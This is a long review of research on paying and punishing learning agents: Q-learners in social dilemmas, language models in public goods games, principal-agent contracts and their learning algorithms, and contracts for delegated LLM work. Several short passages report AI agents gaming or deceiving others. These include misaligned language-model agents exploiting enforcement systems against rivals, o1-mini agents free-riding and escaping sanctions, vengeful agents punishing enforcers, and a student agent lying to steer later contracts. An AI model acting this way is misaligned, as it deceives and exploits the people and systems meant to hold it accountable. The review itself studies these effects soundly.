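Any loss from punishing teaches a reinforcement learner to stop, because it does not punish out of anger. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) is the clearest test of this. Five Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points to take 3 from another. If the target had defected, the program gave the punisher a bonus.

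With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector lowered the punishing agent's reward by a net 3. The agents never learned to punish, and they failed to cooperate. With a bonus of 12, punishing raised the agent's reward by a net 2, and the agents learned to cooperate in every version of the experiment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected reputation to make up for the smaller bonus. An agent's public score rose when it punished a defector, and in some versions agents could use these scores to choose their partners. A good reputation might compensate people for punishing, but it did not compensate these learners. The learners punished on harsher terms than the human players, who could take a tenth of someone's earnings for a single token. Punishment might have worked better if it had taken less of the punisher's reward. But the punisher would still lose reward at once and gain from the other agent's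 cooperation only later, the same delay that kept ordinary learners from giving up reward to use the lever.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the bounty for punishing an offender came out of the offender's points. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gathered berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry and reduced the value of every further berry to 1 point. This delay made it hard for the agent to work out which colour was responsible.

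When the game had a rule against eating the poisonous berry, any agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that hit this offender with a punishing beam lost 20 points but received 35 taken from the offender, for a net gain of 15. If it hit an innocent agent instead, it still lost 20 points, and the target lost 35 that nobody received. Since a berry is worth 4 points, chasing an offender is worthwhile only if the punisher misses fewer than four berries in the meantime.

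Without the rule, agents soon stopped using the beam and never learned to avoid the poison. With the rule, punishment increased before agents began eating fewer forbidden berries, because they could not learn to fear punishment until others had learned to punish. The version without the rule also had no bounty, so the comparison does not show whether agents would have enforced the rule without being rewarded. Dasgupta and Musolesi's results suggest that they would not.

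Köster and colleagues also added a pointless rule against eating one of the harmless berries. Agents that trained with both rules eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one rule, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with one rule went back to hitting innocent agents, but those with two rules did not. The extra rule probably helped by giving agents more offenders to practice punishing while they were learning. Groups with two rules also earned more in the middle of training. This advantage did not last, perhaps because every correct punishment still reduced the group's score by 20 points, even when it enforced the pointless rule.

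### An internal reward for agreeing with the group

In both of these studies, the program determines who deserves punishment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) has the agents learn this from each other. In one of its games, 16 agents eat and replant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so all the agents benefit if they plant the same one. But planting takes time an agent could spend eating, and half the agents prefer red and half prefer green.

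An agent can zap a nearby agent and loses only the time it takes to do so. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

Every agent sees a public record of who could have zapped whom and whether they did, and uses it to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would zap an agent in a given situation. The program adds 0.2 to an agent's training reward when it zaps an agent that the classifier predicts the group would zap, and subtracts 0.4 when it zaps one that the group is predicted not to zap. For comparison, a berry is worth 1 or 2.

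Agents without this internal reward zapped about as often, because zapping also removes a competitor for berries. So punishment can last without an added reward if it helps the punisher directly, but it may not enforce the rule. Agents with the internal reward tended to settle on one colour and earned more as a group, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps. They sometimes settled on blue, which none of them preferred, because the internal reward strengthens whatever pattern of zapping appears early in training.

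The three studies pay for enforcement in different ways:

| Study | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Added reward for correct punishment | Source of the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 35 | The offender |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 10 | 3 | 7 or 12 | Mostly the program |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Time | Time, then 10 | 0.2 in the berry game | The program |

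Vinitsky and colleagues never switched off the internal reward after training, so it is unclear whether the agents would have kept enforcing the rule without it. Enforcement could break down even with the reward in place. They normally stopped training the classifier at a fixed point, but in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, they let it keep learning, and the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that free riding had become so rare that the classifier could no longer predict how the group used to respond to it. Another is that agents kept zapping cooperators by accident while exploring, and the classifier came to label this as approved behavior. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

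A designer can avoid the second-order free-rider problem by having the game itself fine defectors, so that no agent pays for enforcement. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), the fine is larger when more of a defector's neighbours contribute. Outside a simulation, someone would still have to watch the players and collect the fines.

### Language models that can pay to punish

Language models can read the rules of a game and could respond to a threat straight away, as people do. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would also pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally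 among its members.

In the group with sanctions, agents could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing each other and keep the rest. Giving another agent 1 token cost 1, so a reward only moved tokens between agents. Taking 3 tokens from another agent also cost 1, so each punishment destroyed 4 tokens. If nobody punished, an agent would earn 40 tokens per round when nobody contributed and 52 when everyone contributed everything.

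The table shows seven of the nine model settings tested. A free rider here is an agent that contributes no more than 5 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
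| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two o1 models free-rode most, and o1-mini's written explanations include the explicit argument that contributing nothing maximises its own payoff. But reasoning does not always lead to free riding, since o3-mini at the medium setting had no free riders and its agents always chose the group with sanctions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the rows (o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting) come from a single run each.

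The agents' earnings show what enforcement cost. Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and rewards just transfer tokens between agents, so only punishment can bring average earnings below the 40 tokens per round that agents would earn by contributing nothing and leaving each other alone. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have given them about 47.5 per round. They earned 37, which implies that each spent about 2.6 tokens per round on punishment. GPT-4o, which barely punished, earned the most, although Llama contributed far more.

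People playing a similar game made 1.66 punishments per reward, while all the models preferred to reward. People contributed about as much as Llama. Later experiments suggest that punishment may not work on language models as it does on people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions held steady never bought any punishment. This link between punishing more and contributing less is weaker evidence, because agents that contribute less also give each other more reason to punish.

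Punishment seems to help when agents use it in moderation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 agents running the same model repeatedly decided how much to give each other. When the agents could spend resources to punish others, those running Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running Gemini punished too much and lost resources.

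Language models may also tend to leave enforcement to others. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs across three games and never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. This avoids the second-order problem as a tax-funded police force does, provided the group has an overseer. An evolutionary search for rules, by contrast, did find ones in which members punish each other at their own expense.

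### Punishing the wrong agents

Punishment teaches cooperation only if it falls mainly on those who do not cooperate. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators early on, which discouraged cooperation. They began to target defectors after about 140 episodes, because only punishing defectors earned the bonus, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. When agents could not choose their partners, the population later went through small cycles in which defectors became rare, punishment declined, and defection increased again until there were enough defectors to punish.

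When outsiders to the pair punished, agents began cooperating sooner and ended up cooperating more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Allowing both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward. A mistaken punishment lowers the two agents' combined reward by 13, and agents with twice as many chances to punish made more mistakes. The amount of cooperation is therefore a poor measure of whether punishment has helped the group.

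People also punish generous players, sometimes on purpose. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports on a study by Herrmann in which players from some countries, including Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman, punished generous players as readily as free riders. Contributions in these groups did not decline but never reached the level seen in groups that punished only free riders. The players punished most were more likely to punish generous players, which looks like revenge.

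Language model agents showed a similar pattern in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, and punishment slightly lowered contributions overall. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because where the pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, before any agent had a punishment to avenge. How much punishment an agent received in one round also barely predicted how much it punished others in the next.

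Retaliation can still undermine enforcement. One remedy for second-order free riding is a metanorm, a rule that members must also punish those who fail to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that this can lead to an endless series of rules, because somebody must then punish those who ignore the metanorm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed metanorms. But when the agents were prompted to be very bold and vengeful, in two of the ten runs nearly all of them cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the agents saw such punishment as a disturbance of the peace.

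An agent may also punish a rival just to get ahead of it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to. Systems designed to resist this exploitation did so and still penalised real violations, at similar or lower cost.

### Learning to avoid the punisher

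A student that is fined learns to do whatever reduces its fines, and giving up the forbidden act is only one way to do that. Vinitsky and colleagues found another while building their berry game. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and turned grey when it ate, so that others could recognise free riders. Once nearly the whole field was one colour, there was little left to plant, so agents that had done their share looked grey as well. They learned to keep recolouring berries quickly to avoid looking like free riders. The researchers then changed the game so that agents turned grey less often when one colour dominated.

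A student can also avoid punishment by leaving. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, an agent that wanted to free-ride could join the group without sanctions, and o1-mini agents chose that group 72% of the time. The threat of punishment therefore had no effect on the agents it was most needed for. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, by contrast, offenders could not leave.

If a single agent does all the punishing, a student may be able to buy it off. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in public goods games where one leader sees what everyone contributes and can fine anyone except itself. Suppose a group of four includes such a leader and has the payoffs Fehr and Gächter used. A member gains 12 tokens by keeping its whole contribution, so a fine of 15 should deter it. But if the member pays the leader 10 to overlook the free riding, it still gains 2. The leader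 loses 8 from the missing contribution, so it also gains 2 overall, while the other two members lose 8 each.

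## Contracts between a principal and learning agents

An agent usually has to identify free riders to punish them. In the principal-agent problem, the principal cannot see the learning agent's effort, so it offers a contract that pays according to the outcome. Economists call this unobserved effort hidden action.

### The cheapest contract

Suppose action i costs the student cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. That outcome is worth rⱼ to the teacher, which pays tⱼ for it. The cheapest contract that makes the student choose action i is the solution to a linear program:

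minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j

The sum to minimise is the average payment. The inequality with k ensures that no other action leaves the student better off, and tⱼ ≥ 0 is limited liability. As Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, the teacher can solve one such program for each action and then pick the action that leaves it with the most. There are some actions that the teacher cannot induce with any payments, because the student could produce the same mix of outcomes at lower cost by choosing at random among its other actions.

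In the earlier example from Ivanov and colleagues, effort lowers the student's payoff by 0.8 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.9. The cheapest contract that induces effort pays 1 for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one, an average of 0.9.

The student keeps 0.1 above its cost of effort because the teacher cannot take back what a slacker earns by luck. If the teacher could fine the student, it could pay 0.9 for the good outcome and charge 0.1 for the bad one. A slacker would then average zero, and a worker would average 0.8, which equals its cost of effort.

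| Arrangement | Teacher | Student | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, student slacks | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bonus of 0.9 and fine of 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In this case, limited liability only changes how the two divide the gain, but in others it can prevent a worthwhile deal. If a slacking student succeeded three times in ten, the smallest effective bonus would be 1.33 and the average payment 1.2. Effort would still raise the teacher's reward (by 0.93) more than it lowered the student's (by 0.8). But the teacher would keep only 0.2 if it paid the bonus and 0.47 if it let the student slack, so it would offer nothing. The 2024 paper *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* nevertheless treats limited liability as the realistic assumption, on the grounds that contracts requiring the student to pay the teacher are generally unworkable in practice.

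With more than two outcomes, the cheapest contract can look odd. Dütting and colleagues give this example:

| Action | Cost | Chance of outcome worth 0 | Chance of outcome worth 1 | Chance of outcome worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best contract pays the student 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the outcome worth 1, even though an idle student never produces either. Paying for the outcome worth 1 would encourage the student to hold back, because that outcome is three times as likely under moderate effort as under full effort. This contract leaves the teacher with 3.5 on average. Giving the student a fixed share of the outcome's value would leave the teacher with at most 3.

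A fixed share still has advantages. Dütting and colleagues note that the best contract is sensitive to small changes in the costs and probabilities, and may pay less for a better outcome. They also describe Carroll's result that a teacher that knows only some of the student's possible actions gets the best guarantee, whatever else the student can do, by offering a fixed share.

### Contracts over many steps

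Ivanov and colleagues extend the model to tasks with many steps. In each state, the teacher offers a contract, the student sees it and acts, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state. The student therefore has to consider future contracts as well as the current one.

The goal is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing its own policy, starting from any state, including those they would seldom reach. This condition rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out.

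Suppose the student decides twice whether to make an effort. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the teacher offers a bonus of 1 each time and gets 1 on average, while the student gets 0.2 on average. The teacher could do better by threatening to offer no second bonus if the first outcome is bad. This would give the student an extra reason to work at the first step, so a first bonus of 0.9 would be enough. The teacher's average would rise to at least 1.04, and the student's would fall to 0.1.

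But a student that works still gets a bad first outcome one time in ten, and the teacher would then have to withhold a contract that would benefit both. Ivanov and colleagues consider such threats especially unsuitable for learners, which would trigger them more often because they make mistakes and explore.

Their method for finding the equilibrium starts with any set of contracts, such as no payments at all, and repeats two steps:

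1. The student works out its best response to every contract it might see in each state, expecting the teacher to keep to its current policy afterwards.
2. The teacher works out its best contracts, given those responses.

The last step of the task has no future to consider, so both sides get it right in the first round. In the second round they know what the last step is worth, so they get the one before it right too. If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the process reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. When the teacher can see the student's actions, one round is enough. The payments then exactly cover what the student gives up, so it is no better off than without a teacher.

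In a task that never ends, the process may never settle. In a counterexample by Ivanov and colleagues, the student can make an effort to move from one state to another, and the teacher calculates that a bonus of 1.25 is enough to get it to do so. But when the teacher offers that bonus every time the student is in the first state, the student has a reason to stay there, because it sometimes collects the bonus by luck. The teacher would now have to pay 1.65, which it does not consider worthwhile, so it withdraws the bonus. Without the bonus, 1.25 looks sufficient again, and the cycle repeats.

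### What the teacher has to know during training

To apply the method to larger tasks, Ivanov and colleagues train both sides by Q-learning. The student's estimate for each action has two parts, the average payment under the current contract and everything else:

Q(state, contract, action) = average payment now + value of the rest

A neural network learns only the second part, so the student can evaluate a contract it has never seen by adding that contract's payment to the network's estimate. The teacher learns how much each of the student's actions is worth to the teacher after making the smallest possible payment for it. It finds that payment by solving the linear program with the student's estimates in place of the costs.

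The teacher therefore needs access to the student's estimates during training. It could get them by training its own copy of the student, but an independent student would have no reason to reveal its estimates. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict the results of contracts could remove this requirement, but they do not test such a network. After training, they test the teacher on students whose estimates it cannot see.

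A small error in these estimates can greatly reduce the teacher's payoff. If the teacher in the single decision offers 0.99 instead of 1, the student slacks. The teacher is left with about 0.06, less than the 0.16 it would have had with no contract, because it still pays the bonus when the student slacks but succeeds by luck. If it offers 1.01, it loses only 0.009.

Paying slightly too much is therefore safer, and Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging. Suppose the teacher's estimate of each action's value to the student could be wrong by up to 0.04. The estimated difference between two actions could then be wrong by up to 0.08, so the teacher sets the bonus high enough that effort looks better by at least 0.08. This raises the bonus to 1.1 and lowers the teacher's average reward from 0.5 to 0.41. The margin lowers the teacher's reward more when outcomes are a weaker sign of effort. *Contract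 Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies the related problem of a student that may choose any action nearly as good as its best one.

The first tests used projects with ten decisions in a row, each between a free action and a costly one, and the possible outcomes formed a tree of 1,023 states. Without nudging, the teacher came within about 2% of the best possible result against a student that responded perfectly, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that its mistakes were mostly in states that the student rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

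### Paying two agents in the Coin Game

A teacher with several students may have trouble telling who contributed what. Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, and two agents can each work on it at a cost of 0.1. It succeeds 60% of the time if one works, 80% if both work, and never if neither does. When both work, each adds only 20 percentage points, so each needs half of the project's value to make working worthwhile, which leaves the teacher nothing. The formula in Dütting and colleagues' survey implies that the teacher should pay only one agent, with a sixth of the value, and keep 0.5 on average. The second agent then stays idle, even though its work would add twice what it costs.

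The teacher in Ivanov and colleagues' largest experiment avoids this difficulty because it observes every agent's actions. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. An agent receives a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Each agent gains by taking any coin, but their joint reward is higher if each takes only coins of its own colour.

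An outside teacher recommends an action to each agent and pays the agent for following the advice. Like the outsider in k-implementation, the teacher tries to make following its advice each agent's best choice, whatever the other agent does. An exact solution would have to consider every policy the other agent might follow. Ivanov and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the other agent either always follows the advice or always ignores it.

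When tested with the trained teacher, two new agents that learned from scratch reached about the best possible joint reward, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. The agents followed the advice in 80% to 90% of states. Departing from it seems to have done little harm, since neither agent could gain much, on average, by switching policies.

For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that gave each agent a fixed share of the other's reward, again at the teacher's expense. With the same spending, the joint reward was much lower. The scheme paid too much in some states and too little in others. For example, a share that is large enough when the other agent is next to its coin may be too small when that agent is far away.

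The 30% is a cost to the teacher that the joint reward does not include. The teacher valued each unit of the agents' reward ten times as highly as a unit of its own spending, so it was bound to favour cooperation. A teacher that valued the two equally would gain overall only if selfish agents earned less than about 70% of the best joint reward.

On a smaller, three-by-three grid, the teacher again estimated that payments of about 30% would be enough, but the new agents fell short of the best joint reward and did no better than under the fixed-share scheme. They kept finding policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the advice. Ivanov and colleagues then raised the payments by 10% of the joint reward. With this increase, the agents reached the best joint reward and followed the advice in about 90% of states, up from 80%. The fixed-share scheme still fell short after the same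 increase.

### Contracts that agents offer one another

Agents can also make contracts without an outside teacher. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract before play begins. The contract transfers reward between the agents without changing the total, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, an agent could propose that anyone who defects pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

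| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Both agents prefer −1 with the contract to −2 without it, so both accept, and neither ever has to pay the fine. An outsider that could only give bonuses would have to spend 2 in every round for the same result. The contract can use fines instead, but only because the agents have agreed to them.

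Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible joint reward. The proposer can design a contract that penalises any departure from the best joint plan, and because it can keep the whole gain, its own reward is highest when the total is. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could add a fee of 1 for signing. The other agent would end up with −2, the same as if it had refused, and the proposer with 0.

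The right to refuse therefore protects an agent from loss but does not give it a share of the gain. The proof also assumes that only one agent can make proposals. If several can, one of them may deliberately create a situation in which it would do well by refusing the next proposal, and the joint reward may fall.

Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning found good contracts in simple games but struggled in harder ones, probably because the proposer chose a contract before the agents had learned to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first played under randomly chosen contracts until they knew what each contract was worth to them. They then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

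In Cleanup, for example, the contract set a payment for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents shared the cost. The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup and nearly all the other complex games, the two-stage method did at least as well as a single program trained to control all the agents, and better than agents that could give gifts. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly competed. In a simple public goods game, the two-stage method did worse than both the single program and the standard method.

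In one of the games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would be worse off if they let it pass, so a promise to cooperate would not be enough on its own. The ambulance has to pay them to hang back, and it gains far more than it spends.

Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the conditions for payment by hand and let the agents choose only the amount. Ivanov and colleagues' teacher learns both the conditions and the amount. Ivanov and colleagues also tested a fixed-share scheme loosely based on the earlier approach, but it had an outside funder and no hand-written conditions. Its poor result in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence against contracts like the one in Cleanup.

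A student with limited liability has less need to refuse a contract, because it can always take the free action and keep whatever it is paid. This assumes the student knows its best response, which a learner may not, as with the student that kept pulling the lever at a loss. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) gives agents an explicit option to reject a contract, which ends the game.

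Contracts can also make one side worse off without increasing their combined reward. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a learning agent plays a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. When the professor could charge for its recommendations, its average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.55, while the recruiter's fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

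### Learning what to offer from outcomes alone

A teacher that cannot see the student's estimates has to try contracts and watch the outcomes. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always using the best single contract. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that, with m possible outcomes and T rounds, the smallest regret any method can guarantee grows like

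T^(m/(m+1))

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average loss per round therefore takes about 8 times as many rounds with two outcomes, 16 times with three and 2,048 times with ten. These are worst cases, but they show how much a detailed contract can cost to learn.

If the teacher offers only a fixed share, halving the loss takes about eight times as many rounds, however many outcomes there are. Dütting and colleagues explain that the teacher can always safely offer slightly more than the best share, because this costs it only slightly more. Raising a payment in a detailed contract is less safe, because it may make the wrong action more attractive. However, the loss here is measured against the best fixed share. In the example with three levels of effort, the teacher would learn faster how to earn 3 but would never earn 3.5.

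The teacher also does better when it knows more about the student. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies a student with two actions and an unknown cost of effort. Halving the teacher's average loss takes about four times as many rounds if that cost stays the same, and eight times as many if it can change unpredictably from round to round. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a student whose beliefs about how the task works differ from the teacher's. The teacher has to infer those beliefs before it can predict how the student will respond.

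### Students that keep working after the pay stops

A principal that knows how an agent learns may be able to exploit that agent. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers "mean-based" learning methods, such as multiplicative weights. These methods keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely choose an action whose total is far below the highest.

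In one example, success is worth 1 to the teacher. The student can do nothing and always fail, spend 1/6 and succeed half the time, or spend 1/2 and always succeed. With a contract that never changes, the teacher can earn at most 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose the teacher pays just over 2/3 for each success in the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The student makes the full effort in the first half. The teacher earns about 200, and the student's totals for full and moderate effort both reach about 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. When the pay stops, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 1/6. The student therefore switches to moderate effort and continues for the remaining 600 rounds, by which time that total has fallen to zero. The teacher earns another 300 in those rounds without paying anything.

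The teacher ends up with about 500 instead of 400. The student loses everything in the second half that it gained in the first. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract and prove that no other sequence of fixed-share contracts does better against such a learner. The Q-learner at the lever would be much harder to exploit this way, because old payments soon stop affecting its choices.

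In some problems, this leaves both the student and the teacher better off than the best unchanging contract would, because the teacher can afford to pay for more effort early on. But *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) notes that in repeated auctions, a seller can extract nearly all the gains from trade from learners of this kind.

A student can protect itself by using a no-swap-regret learning algorithm. For each action, the algorithm checks whether the student would have done better by replacing that action with another one every time, and corrects the mistake if so. In the second half of the example, the student would have saved 1/6 per round by doing nothing whenever it chose moderate effort. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that a teacher can earn only slightly more from a no-swap-regret student than from one that calculates its best response to a single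 contract.

The teacher also has to know when the relationship will end. If the example stopped after 600 rounds, the teacher would have earned only 200, the same as with an unchanging contract. If it continued for 2,400 rounds and the teacher kept paying nothing, the student would stop working after 1,200, and the teacher would end with 500, compared with 800 under an unchanging contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage over an unchanging contract shrinks as the teacher's uncertainty about the end grows.

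### Students that mislead a learning teacher

The student can also exploit the teacher, as the tenant did by refusing a low offer to get a higher one. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a student that reports private information, such as its current costs, in every round and may lie to influence later contracts. The teacher sees only these reports and its own rewards.

Their remedy is for the teacher to wait before using what it has learned. Suppose a lie reduces the student's reward by 1 now and increases it by 10 when the teacher acts on the lie. If the student's discount factor is 0.9, a delay of 22 rounds reduces the present value of that 10 to less than 1, so the student would lose by lying. The student may still gain from small lies, so the teacher also leaves a safety margin in its offers.

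With these precautions, Wu and colleagues prove that the teacher's regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The delay adds little regret over many rounds, but it works only because the student values later rewards less, and the teacher has to wait longer when the student is more patient.

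## Language models as payer and paid

Unlike most of the learners described so far, a language model can read a contract. But it owns nothing, so it is less clear what paying it means. In research on language models, a payment may be a number in a prompt, such as an offer of money for each correct answer. It may also be a reward in training, which changes the model's parameters and so its later behaviour, or a charge for computing, which somebody other than the model pays with real money.

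### Offering a model money

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, and some asked the model to behave like a human participant. Neither had a detectable effect on accuracy. But the tasks left limited room for extra effort. Without any offer, the models averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks, and answers longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) counted as wrong.

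Offering a model money may raise the motivation it reports without improving its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model reported higher motivation before a task when it was offered money (85.0, up from 81.0), but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01, and it wrote about 3% less. Threatening it with a loss of money made it write 4% more but did not significantly change its performance.

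Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared persuasive wording with added resources in 240 runs, using two models and 60 tasks. The wording had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated more computing raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, so each success cost nearly three times as much. Su counts such an allocation as a genuine incentive because the agent uses it. But in these runs the computing may have helped simply as a better tool would, whether or not the prospect of getting it influenced the model.

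### Contracts for delegated work

Running a language model costs money, which gives the provider an ordinary conflict of interest. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out that a customer who pays by the token cannot see which model wrote the text, so the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one. They propose paying for quality instead. The student here is the provider, which uses the language model as a tool.

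Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the student choose both the model and the number of tokens to spend. The teacher sees neither choice, as in the hidden-action model, and pays a fixed share of the value of the result. A model that spends x tokens on a question reaches an accuracy of

M (1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach, b is the number of tokens it uses before it gets anything right, and k sets how fast accuracy then rises. The student's profit is its share of the accuracy minus the cost of the tokens.

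Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to several small models on a set of mathematics problems. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters levelled off at 50% accuracy, and one with 3 billion at 82%. They set the cost per token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger, in units where one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the teacher. The table shows the calculated results when the student picks the most profitable number of tokens for each model.

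| Share offered | Model | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Student's profit | Teacher keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Smaller | 686 | 47% | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| 35% | Larger | 582 | 70% | 12.8 | 45.4 |
| 40% | Smaller | 711 | 48% | 15.5 | 28.6 |
| 40% | Larger | 610 | 71% | 16.4 | 42.9 |

With a 35% share, the student uses the smaller model because it earns 0.3 more that way, but this choice leaves the teacher with nearly 15 less. With 40%, the student switches to the larger model, and the teacher keeps 42.9 instead of 30.7 despite giving away a larger share. Sreenivas and Larson calculate that the student should switch at 36.7%, so that is the best share for the teacher to offer and would leave it with about 45.

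Limited liability prevents the teacher from charging the student up front. Without that limit, the teacher could do better still by letting the student keep the whole value of the work and charging a flat fee of about 62, which is all the profit the student could then make. The student would choose the best model and number of tokens because it would bear the full cost and receive the full benefit.

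To see whether learners would find these contracts, Sreenivas and Larson used bandit algorithms, which try options and keep a running estimate of what each one earns. The student first trained for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions with randomly chosen shares. It learned to switch models at a share of 40.9%, somewhat above the theoretical 36.7%. The student then stopped learning while the teacher trained against it for 3,000 episodes, choosing among 21 possible shares. The teacher settled on a share close to the theoretical best.

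The remaining gap could still be expensive. A teacher that used the formula and offered this student 36.7% would get the smaller model's work and keep only about 30. It is safer to pay slightly too much, as with the bonuses in Ivanov and colleagues' contracts.

Sreenivas and Larson used a single random seed and set most of the prices so that the student would have a reason to switch. Their experiment therefore shows that simple learners can find such a threshold when one exists, but it gives little evidence of how often real prices create one.

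The language models in these runs only answered the questions. In a smaller test, three larger language models made the student's decisions, using prompts that listed the prices and the last 20 results. They chose the better model more often as the share rose, but all three spent too few tokens, and two often chose the expensive model when the share was too low to justify it.

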